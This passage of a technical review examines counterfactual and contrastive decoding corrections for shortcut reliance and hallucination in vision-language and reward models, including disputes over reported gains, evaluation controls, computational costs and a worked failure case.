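*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels. The shortcut here is the setting in which an object usually appears. The method combines the model's internal representation of an object with those of other settings, without editing the image. The gain depended heavily on which settings it used. When the researchers replaced the real settings with random numbers, one version of CLIP fell from 77.2% to 59.9%, while another still rose from 75.7% to 77.4%. So a good result on one model is weak evidence that a badly built second input will be harmless on another.

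Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, correct for the length of a text instead of a separate component. They worked with process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematical problem. When another model rewrote the steps in more words without changing their meaning, the scores went up. The correction uses a second model, called the bias estimator, which receives the step with random noise added. The noise is meant to hide the meaning and leave surface features such as length. The corrected score is:

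(original score − *c*) × σ(estimate) − α × length

The operator chooses the numbers *c* and α, and σ is the same function as in CF-VQA. The first part has the same form as the corrected version of RUBi, so a higher estimate raises the corrected score of any step whose original score is above *c*. Only the last term always penalizes a longer step.

To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose one. With solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the chosen solution was correct for 44.8% of the problems in MATH500 without the correction and for 48.0% with it. With the correction, the chosen solutions were a third shorter. Retraining the reward model together with the estimator raised accuracy to 49.2%. With solutions from two smaller models, the correction without retraining raised accuracy by 1.6 and 0.6 points.

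Accuracy on MATH500 stayed at 44.8% with either the length penalty or the estimator alone, so the gain without retraining required both. (One of the paper's tables gives 43.2% for the penalty alone, but the average printed beside it fits only 44.8%.) This is some evidence against the simplest alternative, preferring short solutions. Zheng and colleagues also rescored the original and wordier steps after the correction, and the two sets of scores were much more alike than before. This check tests reliance on length directly, because the wordier steps add words without adding reasoning.

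### What the pattern of gains shows

The gains are largest on tests that reverse or remove the shortcut, and close to zero or about one point on other tests. This fits the banana calculation, where a model that correctly weighed answer frequencies needed no correction when those frequencies stayed the same. So a small gain on an ordinary test set means that the model was giving the shortcut too much weight even for that test set, or that the subtraction was fixing something else, such as the balance between labels.

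Gains on different tasks therefore can't be ranked against each other. CF-VQA gains 14 to 17 points on VQA-CP and MID gains one point on MMSD2.0, but these are different kinds of test. MID might gain far more, or lose accuracy, on posts where "weather" no longer signals sarcasm. An operator whose real cases resemble the training data should expect a gain of about one point at best, and should first check whether adjusting the label threshold achieves as much. The case for the correction is stronger when the shortcut is likely to fail in use, provided the correction strength was fixed before anyone looked at the test in which the shortcut fails.

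## Correction during text generation: the method and the dispute over its results

Contrastive decoding corrects a model's choice of each token as it generates text. Researchers have used it mainly against hallucinations, which are statements that the supplied image or document does not support. Papers from 2023 and 2024 reported clear gains for vision-language models. Since 2025, three evaluations have examined whether the subtraction produced those gains. All three found that VCD, an early and widely used method, does not work as intended, but their conclusions about some other methods differ.

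### Correcting one token at a time

Each new token takes six steps:

1. The model receives the full input and the text written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit.
2. The model runs again on a reduced or damaged input with the same text so far, which produces a second set of logits.
3. The plausibility cut-off discards every token whose full-input probability is less than β times that of the most likely token. A common value of β is 0.1.
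4. Each remaining token gets the score (1 + α) × full − α × second.
5. The program chooses a token from these scores.
6. It adds the token to both inputs and starts again.

The fifth step chooses a token by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random, so a token with a probability of 9% comes up 9% of the time.

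Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a plate and a fork, and has written "a plate and a". These invented figures show the next step:

| Next token | Full-input logit | Full-input probability | Noisy-image logit | Corrected score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 3.0 | 54% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| fork | 2.8 | 45% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| lamp | −1.0 | 1% | −7.0 | 5.0 |

"Knife" scores highest at first because knives often lie beside plates. Adding noise to the image barely changes the logit of "knife" but lowers that of "fork", which depended on the visible fork. The subtraction therefore puts "fork" ahead of "knife". It would put "lamp" ahead of both, but the cut-off excludes tokens with a full-input probability below 5.4%, including "lamp", so "fork" is selected.

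The cut-off depends only on the full-input prediction, so it can change the text even without any subtraction. It keeps every token at β = 0, but at β = 1 it keeps only the most likely one, which turns sampling into greedy decoding. Much of the dispute concerns this side effect.

### The main methods and their early results

Contrastive decoding began with text-only models. It ran a weaker model alongside the main one and subtracted the weaker model's predictions from the main model's, which penalised tokens that only the weaker model favoured. Later methods run the same model twice with different inputs.

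Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without a supplied document and subtracts the second set of predictions from the first, which removes part of what the model would have written from memory. He, Yen and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several right answers, the model gave 56.2% of the right answers, up from 52.5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. On QAMParI, which asks for lists, the F1 score rose from 13.5 to 17.5. When the task was to name people born in a given place, the share of correct claims fell from 65.9% to 63.6%, a drop well within the margin of error for that task. Retraining the same model to keep to the supplied text worked better on all three tasks, scoring 61.5% on ASQA, 22.6 on QAMParI and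 86.0% on the birthplace task.

The methods for images differ in how they weaken the second run. Most vision-language models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as an image token.

| Method | Second run |
|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) | The image with heavy random noise |
| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The original image with a misleading instruction |
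| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | Only the image tokens that receive the least attention |
| Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) | Only the image tokens that receive the most attention |

VCD adds noise to hide the objects, so that the model relies on learned associations, such as a knife beside a plate. ICD tells the model that it is "a confused objects detector". SID ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive in an early layer. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, SID kept 100 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens.

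AvisC averages the attention to each image token over selected layers. It then keeps the tokens that score more than one standard deviation above the mean and sets the rest to zero. Chen and colleagues call the kept tokens "blind", on the view that they attract attention without helping the model identify objects. SID and AvisC thus start from opposite assumptions about which parts of the image mislead the model, but both leave most of the image out of the second run.

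Many of the early results come from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present. The rest name absent objects from three sets: random ones, popular ones, and "adversarial" ones that often appear alongside the objects in the image.

Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared several second inputs on POPE and another yes-or-no benchmark, MME. Across three models, average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.0% with VCD's noise, 82.1% with no image, 82.4% with an image shrunk until its details disappeared, and 81.4% with an image edited to include the object named in the question. No method was best in every test. Editing raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE's adversarial set from 75.2% to 82.9%, but lowered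 Qwen-VL's on the popular set from 85.1% to 83.8%. The noisy and shrunken images also changed more right answers to wrong ones than the other two methods did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the predictions from these images staying close to the original predictions, so that subtracting them often penalises the right answer.

These gains depend on the baseline. Without correction, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.2% on the random set in this comparison. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports 83.6% for the same model and kind of question with sampling and 87.1% with greedy decoding. None of the four corrections took LLaVA-1.5 above 87.9%, so switching to greedy decoding might have raised the score nearly as much.

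### A push towards "yes"

Yin and colleagues first tested VCD and SID with greedy decoding throughout, which removes the effect of random sampling. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on two sets of POPE questions, about photographs from the collections COCO and GQA:

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| | Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
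| | Greedy with SID | 87.9% | 42.3% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| | Greedy with VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| | Greedy with SID | 79.9% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often. This helped on the COCO set, where it had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA set, where it already answered "yes" too often. Across all three COCO sets, VCD's average accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 85.5% for plain greedy decoding.

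The cause is VCD's second run, which uses a noisy image. The noise was supposed to make the model invent objects, but it mostly made the model miss them. On the random COCO set, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the questions about noisy images. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" raises the score of "yes", whatever the picture shows. Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked how many uncut fruits were in an image. The model wrongly answered four. As they added noise, its answer fell to three, then two, then none, and VCD left the original wrong answer unchanged.

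Two crude tricks worked about as well as the corrections, though neither gives the model a better view of the image. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random COCO set, they scored 87.6% and 89.6%, respectively.

### A cut-off that imitates greedy decoding

Many of the published gains were measured with sampling instead, where the cut-off can change the answer. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the image and gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%. With sampling, the model would still have answered "yes" 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, an answer needs a probability of at least 9.12%, so the cut-off removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly.

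To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the cut-off without subtraction. On GQA, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models, although the paper's text gives the gain as about 2.5%. On the random COCO set, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the cut-off alone and 87.8% with VCD. The cut-off therefore accounts for less than half of VCD's gain on that set. The push towards "yes" probably explains much of the rest, since VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%.

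On all six COCO and A-OKVQA sets (A-OKVQA is another source of questions), LLaVA-1.5-7B has exactly the same reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers with ICD as with the cut-off alone. Either ICD's subtraction did almost nothing in these tests, or one set of figures appears twice by mistake.

Bendre and colleagues ran the same comparison on longer descriptions of 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object missing from the image, so lower is better:

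| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD and SID include the cut-off here. In every comparison except SID on LLaVA-1.5, five of the six, adding the subtraction made the result worse than the cut-off alone. Yin and colleagues also tested descriptions with greedy decoding in every condition, and the share that mentioned an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. Greedy decoding is therefore a hard baseline to beat for descriptions as well as for yes-or-no questions.

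### What the adjustment contains

Bendre and colleagues also measured how far each method shifted the margin of the "yes" score over the "no" score. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs and selected those it answered "yes". A useful correction would lower this margin when the object asked about was absent and preserve it when the object was present.

The AUC measures how well the shift separates the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" receives less support from the shift than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

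| Method | AUC | Average shift, object absent | Average shift, object present | Wrong "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's result was indistinguishable from chance. ICD usually moved the wrong answers in the right direction, but by far too little to change them, since the median margin was 3.16. SID separated the groups best but still pushed most wrong answers further towards "yes". The test could detect a better method, because an artificial shift based on information in the model's internal state about whether the object was present had an AUC of about 0.89.

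Bendre and colleagues add that whether an answer is right or wrong explains less than 3% of the variation in any method's shift. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 7% of the "yes" answers were wrong. With groups that unequal, and shifts that follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to only about 3%.

Their explanation is that the second run still contains the visual evidence. Suppose a visible chair adds 3.0 to the margin of "yes" in the full run and 2.5 in the second run. At α = 1, the subtraction contributes only the difference between the runs, which contains 0.5 of that evidence. The corrected margin still includes the original 3.0, so the evidence for the chair isn't lost, but the adjustment does little to distinguish a real chair from an invented one.

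To check this, the team trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal state whether the object was present. In the second run, the classifiers' AUC was 0.94 for ICD, 0.80 for SID and 0.78 for VCD. With the full input, it had reached 0.96 by the eighth of the model's 32 layers. The explanation fits ICD well, because ICD leaves the image untouched, but it fits VCD and SID less well because their second runs had lost much of the evidence.

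### A constant and random noise as rivals

If the adjustment contains so little information about the image, something simpler should be able to replace it. Bendre and colleagues first tried adding one constant to the margin of "yes" on every question. The best constant, +0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID.

The model's errors explain why a constant helped. It had missed 1,047 of the 4,500 objects that were present but invented only 257 of the 4,500 that were absent. Because misses were four times as common, a modest push towards "yes" was bound to correct more answers than it spoiled. The team chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, which slightly inflates its score. But they also replaced VCD's shifts with the average of those shifts, a constant not chosen for accuracy, and this scored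 86.48%. The variation in VCD's shift from question to question therefore reduced accuracy.

For descriptions, they kept the cut-off but replaced the difference between the two runs with random numbers of similar average and spread. With LLaVA-1.5, 51.4% of descriptions contained an invented object when the noise was matched to VCD, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. Noise matched to SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. Both kinds of noise also did better than the cut-off alone, which gave 53.4%. Noise cannot improve a description, so differences of about two points in this test may be due to chance. The gap of nearly six points between VCD and its matched noise is less likely to be due to chance.

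### Comparing the right answer with its rivals

In CONCOR, Chen and colleagues remove the "yes" bias by asking the model which of five objects is in the photograph. The four wrong options include one that often appears with an object in the picture and one that suits the scene. For a photograph with a backpack, a book, a phone and a knife, these were a person and a dining table, and the other two wrong options were a zebra and a sink. Each question appears five times with the options in different positions, so preferring a particular letter can't help the model much.

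Their measure compares answers by their gaps. An answer's gap is its full-input logit minus its logit in the second run. The right answer gains on a rival only if the right answer has the larger gap. In the photograph of the plate, the gap is 1.2 for "fork" and 0.1 for "knife", so "fork" gains 1.1 on "knife".

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, every method except VCD raised accuracy at α = 1, but only ICD and AvisC raised it further at α = 3. On three other models, AvisC always raised accuracy and VCD always lowered it. ICD was unreliable and lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP's larger version from 21.8% to 12.8%.

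These results are evidence that some second inputs favour the right object, but the experiment has a weakness, because Chen and colleagues used sampling in every condition and report no greedy baseline. If the second run gives all the options the same score, the difference between the two gaps is just the original margin, so the measure counts a correction whenever the right answer was already ahead. At α = 1, the correction doubles that margin. If the right answer led a single rival by 1, sampling would choose it 73% of the time before the correction and 88% afterwards, while greedy decoding would choose it every time even without the correction.

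SID and AvisC remove most of the image, so their second runs may come close to this case. A stronger α would then help mainly by making sampling more like greedy decoding. SID got worse when α rose, so this can't explain everything, but it could explain a large part of AvisC's gain.

The POPE results point the same way. Chen and colleagues cite AvisC as a real improvement because it found more of the present objects and also invented fewer absent ones. The table sets their sampled results beside the greedy result from Bendre and colleagues, which used the same model and the same number of COCO questions:

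| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE | Present objects found | Absent objects invented | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| Sampling with VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| Sampling with ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| Sampling with SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Sampling with AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy, no correction | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Greedy decoding beats AvisC on all three measures. Small differences in the prompts could affect this comparison, which spans two studies, but AvisC's advantage over sampling does not prove that the subtraction improved the model's use of the image.

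AvisC also failed to help with full descriptions. On the AMBER benchmark, 46.4% of LLaVA-1.5's uncorrected descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 48.0% with AvisC, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. One reason may be that each corrected token affects the text that follows. Chen and colleagues found that all the methods made descriptions richer in adjectives, numbers and similar words. In a separate test, they began descriptions with either neutral or vivid sentences. The continuations contained an invented object 20.0% of the time after the neutral opening and 31.7% after the vivid one. This increase came mostly from the model mentioning more objects, since the share of mentions that were false barely changed (23.7% and 24.1%).

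### Where the evaluations conflict

The evaluations agree about VCD but conflict over ICD and SID. Bendre and colleagues reject both methods, while Chen and colleagues find them useful in at least some settings. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC.

The conflict comes partly from different standards. Bendre and colleagues require a correction to lower the scores of invented objects. Chen and colleagues require only that the scores of real objects rise relative to those of invented ones, which is the right standard when the model has to choose between the two. By that standard, some of Bendre and colleagues' own figures favour SID. They recorded the adjustment to every object among the ten most likely tokens at each step of a description. SID's average adjustment was higher for real objects than for invented ones in all three models: 0.51 and −0.19 for LLaVA-1.5,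 0.57 and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.08 and 0.43 for InternVL3. VCD and ICD showed no such consistent difference. These averages combine many images and positions, so they don't prove that a real object's score rose relative to that of the particular invented object it was competing with. But they contradict the claim that every contrastive adjustment lacks useful information.

Most of the disagreement over results comes from the choice of baseline. SID looks useful when compared with sampling, but much less so when compared with greedy decoding. An operator who already uses greedy decoding has little reason to expect a gain from any of the four methods. For an operator who needs sampling, perhaps to get varied text, the cut-off alone is a sensible first option because it doesn't require a second run of the model.

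The age of the models limits all these conclusions. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL date from 2023, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which Bendre and colleagues used for descriptions, date from 2025. The detailed analysis of the "yes" margins covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B. None of the tests used a leading model from 2026, and such models may make different errors.

### A better-targeted second input

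*MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) keeps the subtraction but chooses what to hide more carefully. Given a question about a video, it uses an object detector to find the objects in each frame. It then adjusts how heavily to mask each object and frame to make the wording of the question as hard as possible for the model to predict. The model computes the second set of logits from the masked video.

On EventHallusion, a benchmark about events in videos, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B from 60% to 82% and that of InternVL3-8B from 35% to 61%. VCD and SID had mixed results on the same models. With Qwen3-VL-2B, both reached 72% on EventHallusion, but SID lowered accuracy on another video benchmark, MVBench, from 55% to 48%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD and SID lowered accuracy on a third benchmark from 63% to about 35%.

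The EventHallusion gains may again reflect a push towards "yes". If "yes" is the positive answer, the uncorrected models' precision, recall and accuracy imply that "yes" is correct for about 70% of the questions. Always answering "yes" would then score higher than InternVL3-8B does even with the new method. Qwen3-VL-2B's 82% accuracy is too high to be explained by a push towards "yes" alone, and its "yes" answers also became more reliable, with precision rising from 76% to 85%.

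In a separate test with questions like those in POPE, the method cut false "yes" answers about absent objects from 40% to 17%. The uncorrected model answered "yes" too often on this test, so a constant shift towards "no" might have had a similar effect. Xiao and Zhou found that their masks worked better than several kinds of noise in the video, but they don't report results for a constant shift or for the cut-off alone.

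### Controls for an evaluator

Four controls can show whether a gain comes from comparing the two runs. Each must use the same model, prompts and questions as the method under test.

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Always choose the likeliest token, without correction | The method only makes sampling less random |
| Cut-off alone | Sample with the method's β and set α to 0 | The gain comes from discarding unlikely tokens |
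| Constant shift | Add one number to the margin of "yes" on every question | The gain comes from a better balance of answers |
| Matched noise | Replace the difference between the runs with random numbers of the same average and spread | Any disturbance of that size would do as well |

The evaluator should choose the constant on validation data, as with α. For tasks with more than two fixed labels, the equivalent is one constant for each label. This control doesn't suit free text, where matched noise is more useful. Sampling and noise are random, so both need several runs with different random seeds.

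Another useful test would combine the correction with a constant. SID's shift separated right from wrong "yes" answers to some extent, but it also pushed answers towards "yes" in general, which could hide any benefit. If the correction and a constant together beat the best constant alone on new questions, the second run has contributed information about the image. None of the three evaluations reports this test. Yin and colleagues also recommend counting the right answers that a method makes wrong, since a small net gain can conceal many new errors.

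## What the extra predictions cost

An uncorrected classifier makes one forward pass per case. The correction adds a pass for each component-only prediction, so correcting for one component takes two passes and correcting for two takes three. The number of passes can be a poor measure of the total computation, because a pass over a short question takes little computation, while preparing a masked input can take more than all the passes together.

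### Counting forward passes

Wu and colleagues express the cost of each method as a multiple of the uncorrected model's cost:

| Method | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1× | 1× |
| Correction for the text only (TFCD) | 1× | about 2× |
| Correction for the text and the image (MID) | 1× | 3× |
| Retraining with wrong labels for incidental content | about 1× | 1× |
| Three specialised models with a gate | about 3× | about 3× |

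In the last method, one copy of the model learns the task normally, and two others also learn to resist shortcuts in the image or the text. A gate selects which copies to use for each case.

With *n* components, the full input and each component alone require *n* + 1 passes. Some shortcuts need two components at once, such as a claim and one retrieved document, so an operator might want to test combinations too. Running every combination takes 2ⁿ − 1 passes:

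| Components | Full input and each component alone | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |

Ten retrieved documents are therefore too many to test in every combination, but an operator can treat them as a single component.

### Why passes differ from waiting time

The computing needed to read an input is roughly proportional to its number of tokens. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens. If the question adds 64, the full input has 640 tokens and the question alone has a tenth as many, so the two passes together take about 1.1 times the computing of the full pass alone. In general, the single-component inputs add up to about the length of the full input, so reading all of them as well roughly doubles the computing, however many components there are. These estimates assume that each partial input leaves the other components out,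 because a grey or faded image still takes up 576 tokens.

The passes can also run in parallel, because the component-only predictions don't depend on the full-input one. The user then waits only slightly longer than the slowest pass takes. But the extra passes still occupy the processor, so a busy server handles fewer requests per hour.

Correcting generated text takes more computation because the second run must supply logits for every token. At each step, both runs have to finish before the program can choose a token. Each run also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at every step. For LLaVA-1.5-7B at the usual precision, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so caching the image a second time adds about 0.3 GB.

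Caches limit how many requests a server can process together. *Attention-aware Inference Optimizations for Large Vision-Language Models with Memory-efficient Decoding* (2026) reports that shrinking each request's cache by about 80% allowed batches around four times larger and cut the total time for 100 questions by up to 54%. Adding a second cache as large as the first halves the number of requests that fit in the same memory.

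### Measured times for generated text

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed two methods that run the model a second time, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on a Titan RTX graphics card. For the second run, VCD uses a noisy image, while their own method, NoLan, omits the image and keeps the text.

| Decoding | Seconds per token | Relative time | Memory | Relative memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.4579 | 1.00 | 13.57 GB | 1.00 |
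| VCD | 0.7537 | 1.65 | 15.09 GB | 1.11 |
| NoLan, fixed strength | 0.6075 | 1.33 | 13.59 GB | 1.00 |
| NoLan, strength adjusted at each token | 0.6277 | 1.37 | 13.59 GB | 1.00 |

Both methods make two passes per token, but neither doubles the time. Omitting the image halves the added time and removes nearly all the added memory. Memory rises little because both passes share the model's weights, which account for most of the 13.57 GB. Caching a second image takes only 0.3 GB of VCD's extra 1.52 GB, so the rest is probably temporary working memory.

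Another set of timings for LLaVA-1.5 shows no time saved by omitting the image from the second run. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) reports 29.65 milliseconds per token without correction, 56.04 with VCD, and 56.35 with PAI, whose second run uses only text. Both corrections take about 1.9 times as long as uncorrected generation. PAI also strengthens the main run's attention to the image, which may add some time.

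More likely, the two papers timed different things. Once a model has read its input, each run processes one new token at a time and must load all the weights from memory for each one, however short the input was. A shorter second input therefore saves time mainly while the model reads the input. Ren and colleagues' times per token are about 15 times longer, perhaps because they include that reading time and average it over the few tokens of a short answer. If so, a text-only second run saves a good deal of time for short answers, but for long ones the total time approaches twice that of a single run.

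### Costs that the pass count leaves out

Preparing the inputs can take more computation than the predictions themselves. To mask a post, MID uses one model to list the meaningful words and another to describe the picture. Each token in their replies takes a pass, and the published prompts require explanations as well as lists. If each reply has 100 tokens, a classification that took one pass needs 200 additional small ones before the correction can begin. The 3× in Wu and colleagues' table doesn't include these passes.

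An operator who trains a separate component-only model may have to retrain it when the data change. Wu and colleagues needed about a day to train each of their specialised models, which fit on one A100 graphics processor.

Tuning the correction strength requires labelled cases and component-only predictions for all of them. The sarcasm dataset has 2,410 validation posts, so making three predictions for each takes 7,230 passes, however many strengths the operator tries. Stored predictions may not be reusable for generated text, so trying 50 strengths on 500 descriptions can mean generating 25,000 descriptions, with two runs for each.

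The correction also needs scores, which a hosted model may not provide. Some services return only text, or probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. A short list can be enough for a classifier with two labels if both appear in it. If the service returns only text, the operator can estimate the probabilities by sending the same input repeatedly, but 100 answers still leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Doing this for three inputs takes 300 requests per case.

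Correcting generated text through such a service is even harder, because the program may have to send two requests per token, each containing all the text so far.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to save computation is to store component-only predictions that will be needed again. If a factory asks the same question about every photograph, the system needs only one question-only prediction. A fact-checking system can store its prediction for a claim and reuse it with new evidence. The prediction for an empty input never changes, so it needs only one pass. A stored prediction is valid only for the same model and exact wording. For generated text, the component-only prediction also depends on the words written so far, so the system can usually reuse only the cache for the repeated prompt.

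The system can also skip the extra passes when the correction cannot change the answer. Two answers can differ by at most 1 in each set of probabilities that MID subtracts, so the subtraction can reduce the leading answer's margin by at most α + β. With strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, any answer that leads by more than 0.6 remains the top answer. With two labels, the system can therefore skip the passes whenever the model gives one label more than 80%. The logit rule has no such limit, because a difference between logits can be any size.

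A gate can skip correction in more cases, but this may leave errors uncorrected. The gate that Wu and colleagues trained for Qwen2-VL selected no correction for 2,233 of 2,409 test posts. Running only the passes needed for its selections would take an average of 1.08 passes per post. But the gate's selection depends on the masked inputs, so the system must still prepare them for every post.

When generating text, a system can limit the correction to uncertain tokens, as Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) do in *Thinking by Subtraction*. They describe the added computation as minimal, but their algorithm still passes every token through the model's layers to extend the second run's cache. Skipping the subtraction therefore saves little of the second run's work. A system could save more by waiting until it reaches an uncertain token and then processing the skipped tokens together.

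Processing existing text in blocks takes less time than generating it one token at a time. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, generate several candidate solutions in chunks and score each chunk under two additional prompts, one that introduces the reasoning as excellent and one that introduces it as wrong. Their method took about 1.5 times as long as the same kind of search without the additional prompts. It also generated 11% to 20% fewer tokens, so the time per token rose by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9, compared with the factor of 3 expected from counting one pass for each of the three prompts.

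The second run can also be smaller than the first. *YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two runs share the model's early layers and split at a middle layer, where the second run loses the detailed image tokens. Only the later layers then need to run twice.

*DoubtLess* (2026), which aims to shorten reasoning, uses a much smaller model for the subtraction. A model with 0.6 billion parameters runs twice per token alongside one with 32 billion, which adds about 4% to the computation. Shorter answers still cut the average time per problem from 156.2 to 119.4 seconds. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes another method that uses a smaller model's predictions to speed up contrastive decoding. For correcting over-reliance, a small model has the same weakness as a separate claim-only model, since its shortcuts may differ from the main model's.

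Retraining moves the extra computation from inference to training. Before retraining, Wu et al. also had to run the original model on masked inputs to choose the training examples. He et al. used partial inputs similarly to train Llama 3.1 8B to keep to supplied statements. They removed some of the statements, had a model write a second answer from the rest, and trained Llama to prefer whichever answer matched the statements it received. Its average F1 score on tasks that required using every statement rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, and it needed no second run at inference.

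### A budget for a million requests

Suppose a classifier labels a million posts with pictures, under these assumptions:

- Each pass uses 0.05 seconds of processor time, including passes over masked inputs.
- A graphics processor costs $2 an hour.
- MID's two preparatory replies have 100 tokens each and take 0.03 seconds per token. The processor handles 12 requests at once, so the replies use 0.5 seconds of its time per post.
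- In 70% of cases, the leading label is too far ahead for the correction to change the answer.
- Retraining takes 24 hours. Masking 19,816 training posts and running the model three times on each takes another 3.6 hours.

| Option | Classifier passes | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0 million | 13.9 | $28 |
| One component, no masking | 2.0 million | 27.8 | $56 |
| Two components, no masking | 3.0 million | 41.7 | $83 |
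| Two components, skipping clear cases | 1.6 million | 22.2 | $44 |
| MID | 3.0 million | 180.6 | $361 |
| MID, skipping clear cases | 1.6 million | 63.9 | $128 |
| MID with a gate that reads the masked inputs | 1.08 million | 153.9 | $308 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 million | 13.9, plus 27.6 once | $28, plus $55 once |

MID takes about 13 times as much computation as no correction, although it makes only three times as many classifier passes. Most of the computation goes into preparing the masked inputs, so the gate reduces MID's total by only 15% even though it removes nearly all the extra passes. Skipping clear cases before any masking reduces the total by 65%.

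Retraining takes less total compute than MID after about 165,000 posts, and less than correcting for two components without masking after about a million.

At this volume, staff time may cost more than computing. Labelling 2,000 validation posts at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours, and every option that needs tuning requires a similar amount of labelling. Delay may matter more than either cost. MID's two replies take 3 seconds even if they run in parallel, and the classifier can't make its component-only predictions until they finish. Without the correction, the classifier needs only one short pass.

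## Why the correction fails when both partial predictions are right

Suppose a model has to label a post positive or negative. The post shows a birthday party and reads "best day of the year", so the picture and the text each point to "positive". This redundant evidence should make the answer safer. But for each partial prediction, the correction lowers the favoured answer the most, so it lowers "positive" more than "negative" twice. If the full-input prediction favours "positive" by only a little, the corrected answer becomes "negative", even though the picture-only, text-only and full-input predictions were all right.

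### How large the lead has to be

Let d be the right answer's margin over its rival with the full input, d_i its margin with the image alone, and d_t its margin with the text alone. If the correction subtracts probabilities, as MID does, then:

corrected margin = d − α × d_i − β × d_t

The right answer loses if α × d_i + β × d_t is greater than d. Some invented figures for the birthday post show this happening at strengths of 0.4 and 0.2:

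| | Positive (right) | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Minus 0.4 × image only (0.75, 0.25) | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Minus 0.2 × text only (0.80, 0.20) | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Corrected score | 0.14 | 0.26 |

"Positive" led by 0.20, and the subtraction removed 0.32 of its lead. A larger initial lead would have saved it at these strengths, but not at strengths of 1:

| Full-input probability of "positive" | Margin before correction | Margin at α = 0.4, β = 0.2 | Margin at α = β = 1 |
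|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.90 |
| 92% | 0.85 | 0.53 | −0.25 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.10 |

At full strength, the correction fails even when the full-input prediction is completely certain, because the two partial margins add up to 1.10 and no full-input margin can be larger than 1.

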